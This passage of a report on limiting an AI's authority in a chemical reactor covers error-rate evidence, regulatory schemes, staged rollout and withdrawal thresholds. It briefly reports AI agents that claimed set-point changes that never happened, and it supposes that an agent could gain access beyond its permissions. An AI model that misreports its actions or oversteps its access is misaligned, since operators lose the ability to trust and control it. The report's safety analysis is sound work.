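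Such a count can disprove a claim much faster than it can prove one. If the AI really erred once in ten years on average, the chance of two or more errors in the first year would be about one in 200 (own arithmetic). After two genuine interlock actions in a year, the company should abandon the claim instead of blaming bad luck.

### Simulation, similar plants and prior knowledge

A simulator could shorten the 34 years because it runs faster than a plant. At a thousand times real speed, it would cover 300,000 hours in 12.5 days. Using a language model would slow this down. If an AI made a decision every ten minutes and needed 405 seconds for each one, as the slowest set-up in Vyas and Mercangöz's experiments did, a single copy would need 23 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need a little over a week (own arithmetic).

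The harder problem is choosing what to simulate. Alhazmi's language models tripped the plant in 3 of 156 runs, but nobody can convert that into trips per year, because Alhazmi chose the disturbances. A company can partly avoid this problem by estimating separately how often each situation occurs and how often the AI handles it wrongly. Suppose the invented reactor's thermometer reads too high once in five years, and the AI then makes a dangerous error in 20% of simulated runs. This situation contributes 0.04 errors a year (own arithmetic). The company would add up such contributions, and could use most of its computing time on the rare situations. The total would still omit every situation nobody thought of, and would depend on a simulator that may be wrong in extreme states.

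Evidence from similar plants avoids the simulator's errors. Ten plants running the same AI would collect 34 years of operation in about three and a half years. As a precedent, IEC accepted extensive operating experience in 2003 as part of the evidence for the rare safety functions at the highest level of IEC 61511, provided the experience came from a similar environment and a system of comparable complexity.

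That condition is hard to meet with AI, because two plants that buy the same product may train it on their own data, connect it to different instruments and give it different limits. The plants may also lack the same experience. If none of the ten has ever used a slower-reacting raw material, their combined record contains no evidence about it, and a supplier who switches to that material could cause errors at all ten in the same month. Pooled experience is most convincing when a narrow AI writes the same set points on nearly identical equipment and the plants share a log of errors.

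Conservative Bayesian methods let a company combine test results with what it already knows. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires assessors to state, before the test, how likely they think each possible error rate is, which is usually more than they can justify. The conservative version requires only a limited statement about the error rate, and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with that statement.

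Suppose assessors are 90% confident, from the design and earlier tests, that an AI errs less than once in a million hours, and they want to be 95% confident that it errs less than once in 100,000 hours. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one error in a million hours and a 10% chance that it is just worse than one in 100,000 hours. About 83,000 error-free hours, or nine and a half years, would then be enough to reach 95% confidence (own arithmetic).

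This saves almost 25 years, but only because the assessors start with 90% confidence. If they start with 50%, they need about 37 years, which is longer than without the method (own arithmetic). The 90% confidence must also be in a rate ten times better than the one they want to prove. Engineers can have good reasons for such confidence in a simple device that they can analyse completely. They rarely have them for a learned system whose decisions nobody can trace, which is where the company most needs the method.

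### How precise the result is

All these figures are uncertain. Bridges and colleagues estimate that a typical factor in such calculations could be ten times too high or too low. Errors don't reliably cancel when the analyst multiplies the factors, because the same management controls maintenance, training and testing. A site that neglects its interlocks probably neglects its alarms too. The invented reactor's 0.000005 could therefore easily be 0.00005, which would miss the target.

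Bridges and colleagues go further and call any calculated frequency below 0.0001 a year meaningless, since common human errors in operation and maintenance probably outweigh everything else at that level. They compare this with nuclear power, where licensing calculations predict one core meltdown per million years of reactor operation. They count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 years of operation, or eight with three they describe as unpublished. That is 600 to 900 times the predicted rate (own arithmetic). The comparison is rough because it groups reactors of very different designs and countries, and readers can't check the three unpublished cases, but even the five published ones leave a gap far too large to explain by rounding.

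Beedle has the opposite concern, that LOPA can show a large gap in protection where none exists, because it combines strict rules on independence with cautious figures for equipment and people, and that companies then spend heavily for little benefit. Bridges and colleagues agree that industry has often overestimated risk in this way. The objection is reasonable for ordinary equipment with a long record, but weaker for the AI's error rate, because there is no such record to show that an estimate of once in ten years is cautious.

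If Bridges and colleagues are right about the limit of 0.0001, neither the reactor's result nor its target is a believable prediction. They advise trusting the comparison between alternatives more than the numbers themselves. For the invented reactor, letting the AI rank the alarms makes an explosion ten times as frequent whether the AI errs once in ten years or once in three, provided the alarm layer's probability of failure really was 0.1. The company can act on that difference without knowing the AI's true error rate.

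## Deciding how much authority the AI may have

The company that runs the hypothetical reactor has to decide what its AI may do, even though it doesn't know how often the AI will be wrong. Nobody can yet show an error rate low enough to rely on, but the company can still decide because physics and independent safeguards can limit the harm from errors. It should therefore assume that the AI will fail, work out what the plant would do, and grant only authority whose worst outcome it can accept.

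### How much the error rate still matters

The claim about error rates is well supported. In 2024, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They also thought most AI systems were too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. A company would also need 34 error-free years to prove a rate of fewer than one error in 100,000 hours.

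The claim doesn't hold for every error rate, though, because a company can demonstrate modest performance on a narrow task. One target for an AI that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds is to detect 90% of the serious defects, shown with 95% confidence. An AI that found all of 29 representative defects would meet it (own arithmetic). But nobody can show in a reasonable time the far lower error rate needed where an error could cause an explosion.

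The AI's error rate still matters even when the assessment assumes that the AI fails. If the invented reactor's AI were wrong almost all the time, the estimate would be about 0.0001 explosions a year, ten times the target, even with every safeguard in place. The company therefore needs the AI to err no more than once in five years. Proving this would take 15 error-free years (own arithmetic), although a few genuine interlock actions could disprove it much sooner.

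The protection that physical limits give depends less on the AI's error rate. A feed pump too small to deliver a dangerous flow limits the accumulation however often the AI errs. A company that can change the equipment should do that first, and consider error rates only for the dangers that remain.

### Where the limits on harm break down

Whether safeguards can limit the harm depends on what the AI can reach. Suppose the reactor's AI is an agent with engineering rights, and the interlock, the quench and the alarm all run on programmable controllers on the same network. One wrong sequence of commands could lower the interlock's limit, disable the quench, silence the alarm and cool the vessel. If every AI error took this form, one error in ten years would mean one explosion in ten years, 10,000 times the target (own arithmetic). Most errors would not do all of this, but the company could no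 longer count on any of the three safeguards.

The company may not know how far the AI's access extends. CISA and its partners report that suppliers now build AI into control devices, and that some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. If a supplier isn't open about its product, the plant's staff may not know about functions that make external connections or change engineering workflows. An agent that can write and run its own programs might also find a password or a software flaw that gives it access beyond its listed permissions.

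A quick test is to cross out every safeguard that a network command could change, then recalculate the risk. If the reactor's interlock and quench are hard-wired, only the alarm is crossed out, and the risk is five times the target. If nothing is hard-wired, no protection remains. The company should then cut the AI's access or rebuild the safeguards before it discusses giving the AI authority.

An incomplete hazard study is harder to notice. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report on AI in nuclear installations, points out that incomplete system requirements leave the risk assessment without a clear reference point, which makes failures difficult to identify. On the invented reactor, a team that recorded "longer batch" as the result of a low temperature might have relied on the feed trip at 100 °C. Even if the team had assumed that the AI would fail, tested the trip and found it working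 correctly, a cold, fast feed followed by a loss of cooling would still have taken the vessel to 177.5 °C.

The best protection against undiscovered dangers is to limit the AI to operating conditions in which the plant has long experience. If the AI can only hold the vessel between 78 and 82 °C at the normal feed rate, it cannot trigger a danger that the team missed at 65 °C. Long experience does not guarantee safety, as the explosion at the British dye factory showed, although the temperature in that batch had left its normal range beforehand.

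So the argument works for a narrow AI on a well-understood reactor. It is much weaker for an agent with wide network access, or for a process that nobody has studied thoroughly, because the company doesn't know what outcome it would be accepting. In either case, the company should give the AI no write access.

### AI that would reduce the total risk

Assuming that an AI will fail can lead a company to refuse one that would prevent more harm than it causes, which leaves people exposed to the greater risk. The three nuclear regulators give the example of a glovebox for radioactive material. If AI removed operators from a hazardous process there, the risk that it would damage the containment might be negligible compared with the radiation dose the operators would avoid. The regulators advise designers to plan how to recover from such a failure.

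They give no figures, so the example illustrates the argument but doesn't show that it holds for a particular glovebox. The example also conflicts less than it seems to with the assumption that the AI will fail. The operators avoid radiation every working day, and the harm from the AI is the kind that a company can assume will happen, examine and perhaps accept. The objection is stronger where an AI's failure could kill someone but people doing the same job fail more often.

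British nuclear law allows for that case. The operator of a nuclear site has to show that it has reduced risks as low as reasonably practicable, and ONR says this demonstration may cover all the relevant risks over the plant's whole life, and even related risks at other plants. ONR wants companies to compare the AI, including its benefits, with the alternatives, but acknowledges that there is often little real-world data for this.

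Showing that an AI errs less often than people do may still take much less evidence than showing that its error rate is below a fixed limit. Suppose that operators who run the invented reactor by hand feed a cold vessel once every two years. Six years without that error would show with 95% confidence that the AI makes it less often than they do (own arithmetic), and ten nearly identical plants could build up six years of operation in about seven months. Where people already do the job almost perfectly, an AI can't be justified by making fewer errors. In one of ONR's examples, staff who sort nuclear waste by hand, with a radiation check, put nothing in the wrong category. The AI meant to replace the manual step detects about 80% of the items it should. The case for it rests on speed, cost and keeping people away from the waste.

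The objection is weak for the invented reactor, because the interlock stops an operator's cold feed as well as the AI's. By insisting on the interlock, the company gives up some optimisation but no safety. The objection is stronger where no independent safeguard can work and people often make dangerous mistakes. A company that relies on the objection should count only reductions in harm in the AI's favour, because lower costs don't make a process safer.

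### Four regions and six usage levels

The three nuclear regulators sort AI systems by two properties, how much a failure would matter and how independently the AI acts. This gives four regions:

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts with supervision or on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three, such as help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region four, such as AI-optimised control and protection |
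| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region one | Region two |

Companies may have more flexibility in region one. In region two, staff have less time to respond to a fault, and the AI needs regular maintenance so that its performance doesn't decline. In region three, people can check each output before anyone acts on it, but an error they miss could do serious harm, so the regulators ask for a robust checking process. They also warn that one AI used at several reactors could cause the same failure at all of them. In region four, people may be unable to check the output in time, so safety depends on the AI itself or on more robust systems that back it up.

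If the invented reactor's AI writes set points without approval, it belongs in region four. Requiring approval moves it to region three, but only if the operator can recognise a dangerous request. The scheme does not specify whether to judge the significance of a failure before or after counting the safeguards. Judging it afterwards is risky because a company could place its AI in region two on the grounds that the interlock would prevent an explosion, then remove the interlock years later because everything in region two is supposed to be harmless. It is better to choose the region as if the safeguards were absent and record separately which safeguards make the AI acceptable.

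The regulators say that the chart doesn't show how to quantify the risk. It also doesn't distinguish between an AI that controls a process and an AI that protects it, since both can be in region four. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2024, makes that distinction. It defines usage levels by the AI's relationship to a safety function, such as an automatic shutdown:

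| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions, for example because it only runs diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety-related system, where the function it helps to develop can make automatic decisions |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety-related system, without such automatic decisions |
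| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly, for example by causing more demands |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

The report combines these levels with three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards don't fully cover class II, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover the rest. No known set of methods is sufficient for class III. A small, fully analysable model might qualify as class I, while a large language model would be hard to place in any class but III.

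The invented reactor's AI is at level C. Separating the interlock from the AI's network doesn't move the AI to level D, because every cold feed the AI causes is another demand on the interlock. If the company used the AI as the interlock, the AI would be at level A1, where a class III technology is hardest to justify.

TR 5469 contains no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them, along with guidance and examples in further parts, but it was still a draft in 2025. A company should check the status of TS 22440 before citing either document in a safety case. CISA and its partners noted in December 2025 that international AI standards were mostly written for office IT. The three standards they recommended, from the European standards body ETSI, are all about cyber security.

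### Language models and safety decisions

The same agencies advise that AI such as large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that it can invent plausible but false information, which operators then use. They also mention that developers usually build randomness into a language model's answers. So a model that handles a situation correctly in one test may handle it differently the next time. The agencies associate language models mainly with business networks, where the models may work on data exported from the plant, and consider simpler predictive models typical of the plant itself.

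The guidance is voluntary and cites no experiment for this advice, but later experiments support it. Joo and Kim's agents reported set-point changes that had never happened, and Alhazmi's language models prevented trips no better than a table of fixed rules. Newer models may do better, but a company would still have to show how rarely they fail.

It is useful to treat a decision as a safety decision if a wrong answer could cause an accident that nothing else would reliably stop. Tripping the reactor and bypassing an interlock clearly count. Lowering the temperature to 65 °C looks like a production decision, but it counts too, because it can lead to an explosion on the invented reactor. Under this definition, a language model could be allowed to choose a temperature between 78 and 82 °C on a reactor with a working interlock, but not to decide whether to bypass that interlock.

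On this reading, the advice is compatible with the nuclear regulators' view that AI can be acceptable where simpler systems catch its failures. Because nobody can establish the reliability of the AI component, they expect the system's overall reliability to come from its architecture. They say that if conventional components limit what the AI can output, it may be possible to eliminate the consequences of an unexpected failure. For a decision aid in a reactor control room, they would have the plant's operator apply existing standards for control rooms and software, identify where the AI doesn't fit them, and address those gaps with other measures.

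These measures could be conventional systems, or AI-based techniques that give some confidence about how the AI could fail. Conventional systems are preferable where both are possible, since a second AI may miss the same problems as the first. The regulators' paper states that it represents neither requirements nor guidance, and acceptance by one of the three regulators doesn't bind the others.

### ONR's trial safety arguments

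ONR has tried this approach in regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and companies work through a concrete proposal before anyone applies for permission. A 2023 pilot examined two uses of AI and found that new data with a different level of noise could harm an AI's performance. It recommended monitoring for drift so that the AI doesn't inadvertently defeat safety measures.

A second, more detailed project ran from September 2025 to March 2026 with the Environment Agency, HSE, the defence nuclear regulator and four nuclear companies. One test case was weld inspection, and the other covered two tasks in handling nuclear waste. All the models would classify images or video and stay fixed after training.

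| Task | What the AI would do | Performance | What could catch its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Sort X-ray images into cleared and defective, then grade the defects | Target of 90% of actionable defects, with 95% confidence | A radiographer reviews the actionable defects and samples the cleared images |
| Sludge handling | Judge from video how runny the sludge is and advise how far to fill a container | Target of two out of three drops of sludge right | Qualified staff decide |
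| Waste sorting | Identify particular items by sight | About 80% detection now | A radiation detector without AI checks the items it identifies |

These checks catch some kinds of error better than others. If the weld AI misses 10% of actionable defects and the radiographer re-examines one in ten of the images it cleared, about 9% of the defects get through even if the radiographer never makes a mistake (own arithmetic, with an invented sampling rate). The 90% target is the current industry standard, so this needn't be worse than today's practice, but the human check adds little protection against missed defects. The radiation detector can show that the waste AI picked the wrong item, but it doesn't check an item the AI overlooked unless something else sends that item to it.

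The developers of the weld inspection models trained and tested them only on images with defects. This test can measure how many defects the AI misses, but it is a poor guide to how often the AI would raise a false alarm on a sound weld. False alarms cause unnecessary repairs, and if there are too many, the radiographer may stop taking them seriously.

The participants drafted mock safety arguments for the test cases. Each had three claims, for which a company would have to supply reasoning and evidence:

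1. The company has defined the system's requirements sufficiently.
2. The system meets the requirements at the start.
3. The system will continue to meet them.

For the invented reactor, most of the difficulty is in defining the requirements. If they require only that the AI keep up production and avoid overheating, an AI that runs at 65 °C with a fast feed can satisfy them on the first day and for years afterwards. They must also require that the contents stay below 170 °C if the cooling fails. Someone has to understand the cold-feed hazard to write that requirement, so the argument can't replace the hazard study.

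ONR reports that the discussions revealed no fundamental reason why these concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation. Whether they can meet the safety requirements depends on their detailed design and use. In some concepts, the AI had a minor role and other steps partly made up for its errors. According to ONR's summary of a research report it commissioned, researchers have so far found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure has significant consequences, but companies can still use AI successfully alongside other technology in many nuclear applications. ONR adds that it is beginning to see signs that a suitable architecture may be enough to demonstrate safety in some of these applications.

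ONR's report on the project, dated April 2026, states that it is not a formal regulatory position and that an independent team will assess any real application. The report is also based on limited information. The project's stated aim was to accelerate the use of AI, and a government programme with a similar purpose funded it. The conclusion is essentially that workshops revealed no fundamental obstacle. This is useful to a company deciding whether to continue development, but it is little evidence of whether a particular AI is safe. None of the tasks involved controlling a chemical process.

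### Legal duties for AI safety components

In Britain, much of the law sets goals and leaves the method to the company. A supplier's certificate doesn't transfer a nuclear operator's legal accountability to the supplier. ONR stresses that the operator remains accountable even if a contractor supplies the AI, and therefore needs enough expertise of its own to judge what it is buying.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific. It imposes extra duties on high-risk AI, which includes certain safety components of regulated products. Annex III separately lists particular uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, amended the Act and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". It explains that an AI has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or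 property, but not if it is intended solely for purposes such as optimisation or automation.

Legal classification differs from setting authority by consequence. The supplier of the invented reactor's AI could describe it as an optimiser, although its errors could cause an explosion. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary, says that AI for optimisation escapes automatic classification as high-risk only if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. On that reading, calling the AI an optimiser would not exempt it. To count as high-risk, however, it would still have to be part of a covered product or have a listed use, and set-point software that a chemical company adds to its own plant may meet neither condition. The company should therefore check which legal category applies, but should not use the category to judge how dangerous the AI is.

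The rules for machinery have also changed, because the 2026 amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act whose products mostly follow their own legislation. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments of an AI safety component under the AI Act and the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the European Commission has to write the requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that these requirements must reflect the AI Act's key obligations.

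The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation begins to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply to the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules begin to apply to AI in regulated products, and the Commission's deadline for the machinery requirements expires |

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change because it leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules until 2028. Its example is a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a person. The concern is reasonable, but the Act's duties don't apply to high-risk AI in other regulated products before August 2028 either. The change delays the rules for machinery further only if the Commission is late or gives manufacturers more time.

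Some duties also start earlier. The law firm Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) describes a rule that will require an independent body, from January 2027, to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Gowling reads it as covering any machine learning used for safety functions. The wording is ambiguous, since a model that stays fixed after training doesn't obviously evolve. The interpretation could determine whether collision avoidance in Chambers' self-driving factory vehicle needs outside assessment.

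The AI Act doesn't automatically require an outside assessor for high-risk AI. Where product law allows it, a manufacturer can rely on harmonised standards, European standards that give a legal presumption of compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. For now, a company has no complete set of AI standards to fill the gaps in its own assessment.

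### Five decisions for the reactor

The decisions below assume that the invented reactor has a hard-wired 75 °C interlock with its own thermometer and a cold-feed alarm on a separate panel. They also assume that a laboratory has confirmed the 40% unreacted share at 75 °C for the fastest feed the pump can deliver. If any of these conditions is not met, the AI gets no write access.

The company lets the AI give advice on temperature, feed rate and maintenance. If an operator follows bad advice and cools the vessel, the interlock stops the feed, and the contents reach at most 150 °C. But an operator can do things the AI can't, such as bypassing the interlock, so bad advice could do more damage than the AI's own commands. The AI therefore may not recommend overriding a safeguard or restarting after a trip. Staff make those decisions under a written procedure. Advice to postpone maintenance on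 the cooling or the safeguards needs a separate review, because its effects may appear only months later.

The AI may also write the two set points, but it can only choose a temperature between 78 and 82 °C, instead of the original 60 to 90 °C, and a feed rate up to the normal one. An operator has to approve anything else, and the controller rejects temperatures below 75 °C even with approval. The AI's account can write only these two values. If the limits in the controller fail, the interlock still keeps the temperature below 170 °C in the worst case, and the estimated explosion frequency is half the target if the AI errs once in ten years. The narrow range allows less optimisation than the company hoped for, but trials in the working plant can show whether to widen it.

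The company gives the AI no direct control of equipment, except for a connection that can stop the feed pump but can't start it. With access to the stirrer and the cooling valve, the AI could cause accidents that the 75 °C interlock can't prevent, such as by stopping the stirrer in a warm vessel. The ordinary controllers already operate this equipment well, so the company would take on these risks for little benefit. Stopping the feed is safe at any temperature on this reactor, and a mistaken stop only delays production. An operator has to restart the pump.

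The company doesn't allow the AI to change interlocks or any alarm that counts as a protection layer. Letting it rank the cold-feed alarm would make an explosion ten times as frequent, because the AI that caused the cold feed could also hide the warning. The AI may sort the remaining alarms on an extra screen, since operators handle alarm floods better when the critical alarms come first. The original list stays visible, so the operator can still find an alarm that the AI has ranked too low.

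Finally, the company may not count the AI as a safeguard in its risk estimate. To replace the interlock, the AI would need to pass about 600 realistic tests without a failure, whereas a thermometer and a relay with a long record can do the same job. The AI can still estimate the amount of unreacted material and warn the operator or stop the feed early.

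## Extending authority in stages and withdrawing it

The five decisions limit how much authority the invented reactor's AI may have. The AI shouldn't get all of it on the first day, because an error found in a trial does far less damage than one found in production. It also shouldn't keep its authority automatically, because the plant and the AI change. The company therefore extends authority in stages and decides in advance what would make it withdraw that authority.

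### From the simulator to the working reactor

A cautious company would go through six stages:

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | What to settle before going further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | How the AI handles thousands of batches, including faults too dangerous to try | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong | The worst permitted command sequence, checked against laboratory data |
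| Hardware test rig | Real delays, rejected commands and the reach of the AI's account | How the real reaction behaves | Limits that the controller enforces, and a working off switch |
| Running beside the plant without acting | What the AI would have done with real, noisy data | How the plant would have responded | The reason for every proposal that would have triggered a safeguard |
| Advice | Whether operators understand the proposals and reject bad ones | How the AI performs without operators filtering its proposals | How many proposals operators rejected, and why |
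| Limited set points under supervision | How the plant responds to the AI in ordinary operation | Rare states, and anything outside the limits | The cause of every interlock action, and a rehearsed switch to ordinary control |
| Wider limits | Performance in the newly permitted range | Performance beyond it | Laboratory data for the new extremes, before each widening |

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* describes a persistent gap between reinforcement learning's success in simulation and its use in industry, perhaps because many algorithms need an impractical number of trial runs. It suggests that AI could learn from historical plant data, which reduces the need for risky experiments on a live plant.

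When the AI runs beside the plant with its outputs disconnected, staff can safely give it false data. For example, they can add 5 °C to the temperature the AI receives and see whether it would have cooled the vessel, while the ordinary controller keeps using the true temperature. But the ordinary controller keeps correcting the plant, so errors that build on each other may not appear. In Rosenthal's distillation experiment, the agent adopted a drifted state as its target and the column followed, which it would not have done if the agent had been disconnected.

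At the advice stage, good results depend on both the AI and the operators. The plant may run well while operators reject one proposal in 20, but under direct control the AI would carry out those rejected proposals too. The company has to examine them separately, because they are its best sample of what the AI would do alone.

### Why a quiet trial says little about rare states

Suppose again that the invented reactor's thermometer reads too high once in five years, and that the AI makes a dangerous error in 20% of those cases. A six-month trial has about a 10% chance of including such a fault and a 2% chance of revealing the error (own arithmetic). A year-long trial would raise the chance of revealing the error to only 4%.

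Creating the rare state on purpose is more useful, and staff can do this in the simulator, on the rig and while the AI runs disconnected. The company has to finish these tests before it grants write access, because once the AI writes set points, a false reading could lead it to cool a real vessel. A quiet trial is still worth running because it reveals common problems, such as slow responses or proposals that confuse operators.

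### AI control in working plants

One of the most detailed public accounts describes a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials now owns the plant, which used to belong to the chemical company JSR. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, used reinforcement learning to train an AI to set both valves directly.

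Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, sponsored by Yokogawa, reports ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura's account of how the company gave an AI control in stages. The AI first learned on a simulator built from plant data. Engineers reviewed its behaviour and retrained it if they found an action hard to explain or the energy benefit unclear. For six months, operators checked its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The AI got direct control only after that, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch back to ordinary control.

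The AI then ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Yokogawa (2023) says that the trial continued for almost a year, and that the AI maintained the liquid level with 40% less steam than manual control had needed. Sakura says the AI has now worked for more than four years without model-related problems. Even if it made no dangerous errors in that time, four years would only show with 95% confidence that such errors happen less than once every 16 months on average (own arithmetic).

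The record also covers more than one version of the AI. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new version started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. But the 2023 release says the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a routine shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns, but they leave it unclear how well an unchanged AI has been shown to work on a modified plant.

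In the same Yokogawa account, a plant staff member recalls that during the 35 days several operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had the means to stop it, but some apparently felt they needed permission. Staff also have a reason not to interrupt a trial if its success depends on an uninterrupted run.

Yokogawa later used the same method at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Yokogawa (2025), several AI agents directly control the unit that removes acid gases. The company trained them on a simulator and introduced them in three phases, using the existing control system's safety functions. It reports 10% to 15% less use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases), and about 5% less use of power. The release gives no duration and describes the results as initial because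 a detailed evaluation is still under way. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the rollout proceeded one subsection at a time and left the interlocks intact, but it repeats the company's figures without an independent check. In a rollout like this, operators can't see how all the agents affect each other until the last step.

Google also moved from AI advice to direct AI control in cooling its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI that receives readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and chooses the cooling actions that should use the least energy. It discards actions in which it has low confidence. The local control system checks each remaining command against its own limits, and operators can return to conventional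 rules at any time. If the AI breaks a safety constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.

Gamble and Gao report that energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) puts the savings from the earlier advisory system at around 40%. The figures may not be comparable, but Gamble and Gao say they kept the AI to a narrower operating range and accepted that this could reduce savings. They planned to widen the range "as the technology matures", which is too vague a condition for a chemical reactor.

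Google's researchers later worked with the equipment company Trane to try reinforcement learning in two commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the closest thing to an outside assessment, describes this evidence as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source.

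The survey also explains that the building AI had two kinds of constraint. Designers can guarantee limits on the AI's own actions, but they can only predict whether future sensor readings will stay within limits. On the invented reactor, the range from 78 to 82 °C is the first kind of constraint, and any limit on the vessel's actual temperature is the second.

The clearest 2026 example of language-model agents controlling real equipment is still Joo and Kim's air-drying test plant. Suppliers have mostly announced more limited roles. In July, Emerson (2026) introduced five agents for power and water plants that recommend actions and leave the decision to operators. One ranks alarms during alarm floods, so it could still hide a warning. In December, Emerson (2026) added language-model agents to software for process simulation and refinery planning, which engineers use away from the controls.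 Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announces a more ambitious product for the petrochemical company Borouge International. A buyer would need to know which set points and equipment such a product can change, because "autonomous" can describe very different levels of authority.

In their accounts of Yokkaichi and Google's data centres, the companies report the savings but not how often a limit, interlock or automatic switchover had to intervene. An assessor would need that figure more than the savings.

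### Changes that make an assessment out of date

Plants already have a procedure called management of change, a formal review before any modification. Someone describes the proposed change, specialists examine its effect on hazards and safeguards, and a named person approves or rejects it. Staff then update the drawings, instructions and training before the plant restarts. With an AI in the plant, the procedure also has to cover software, data and access rights.

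| Change | What may no longer be valid | What the review should require |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains the AI | Test results for the old version | Repeat the simulator tests and run the new version beside the plant |
| A supplier updates the model or control system | Test results, and the list of what the AI can reach | Hold the update until tests on the rig are complete |
| New raw material or catalyst | Reaction data, safe limits and the AI's training | New laboratory measurements before the first batch |
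| Altered equipment, such as a larger feed pump | Calculated temperatures and response times | Recalculate the worst case and adjust the safeguards |
| Wider network access | The AI's reachable authority and the independence of safeguards | Repeat the hazard study for every new command |
| A safeguard out of service | The estimated accident frequency | Withdraw the AI's write access until the safeguard works again |

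Retraining is the change companies are most likely to treat as routine, because it often improves the AI. Google's savings grew while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. On the invented reactor, every retrained version would need a review, even if it performed better on average, because it might have become worse in a rare state. The company can make these reviews practical by keeping a library of dangerous test cases and automatically running every new version through it.

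Suppliers can also add AI to equipment that a plant already uses. Yokogawa's Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026. A plant might install such a version for unrelated reasons, so the review should establish which AI functions are active and what they can write to, even if nobody intends to use them.

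Temporary changes, such as taking a safeguard out of service, need a review too. Without the cold-feed interlock, the invented reactor's estimated explosion frequency rises from 0.000005 to 0.001 a year. One week at that rate carries almost as much risk as four normal years (own arithmetic), so waiting for the next scheduled review would be far too slow.

### Drift that no change form records

Management of change begins when someone proposes a change, so gradual changes in the plant do not trigger it. A catalyst may lose strength over several months, deposits may build up on a cooling surface, or a thermometer may slowly go out of calibration. Any of these can make the AI less accurate, even though the model stays the same.

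Chambers argues that periodic or event-triggered reassessments of an AI can miss some risks that change over time. Data quality and drift keep changing the risk, and staff often don't notice until a potentially critical incident occurs. If a company reviews its AI once a year and drift starts at a random time, the drift continues for six months on average before the next review (own arithmetic). A triggered review can happen sooner, but only if someone is measuring the quantity that is changing.

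Chambers gives no measured example of such a missed risk and, in the same slides, recommends moving to trigger-based management. The two positions are compatible if the triggers come from continuous measurements instead of occasional events, and if people use scheduled reviews to look for quantities that nobody is measuring yet.

A monitor for slow drift needs a fixed reference. The invented reactor's monitor should compare each batch with the laboratory data behind the original assessment, because a baseline taken from the previous month's batches would drift along with the plant. The monitor should also record the AI's corrections, because a capable AI can hide drift by compensating for it. If the average set point creeps from 80 to 82 °C, the process has changed even if the product stays within specification.

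### Thresholds for withdrawal

A promise to switch the AI off "if problems arise" leaves too much to whoever is on shift. The company should write down measurable thresholds and say who or what acts on each one. For the invented reactor, they might look like this:

| Measurement | Invented threshold | Response | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated unreacted share at 80 °C, normally 25% | Above 40% once, or above 35% in two consecutive batches | Stop the feed and remove the AI's write access | Monitor separate from the AI |
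| Difference between the control and interlock thermometers | More than 2 °C | Stop the feed and remove the AI's write access | Monitor separate from the AI |
| Commands outside the AI's permission | One | Lock the AI's account | Controller |
| Genuine actions of the cold-feed interlock | One | Return the AI to advice until engineers find the cause | Shift supervisor |
| Time since the operators on shift last ran a batch by hand | More than three months | Run the next batch by hand | Shift supervisor |

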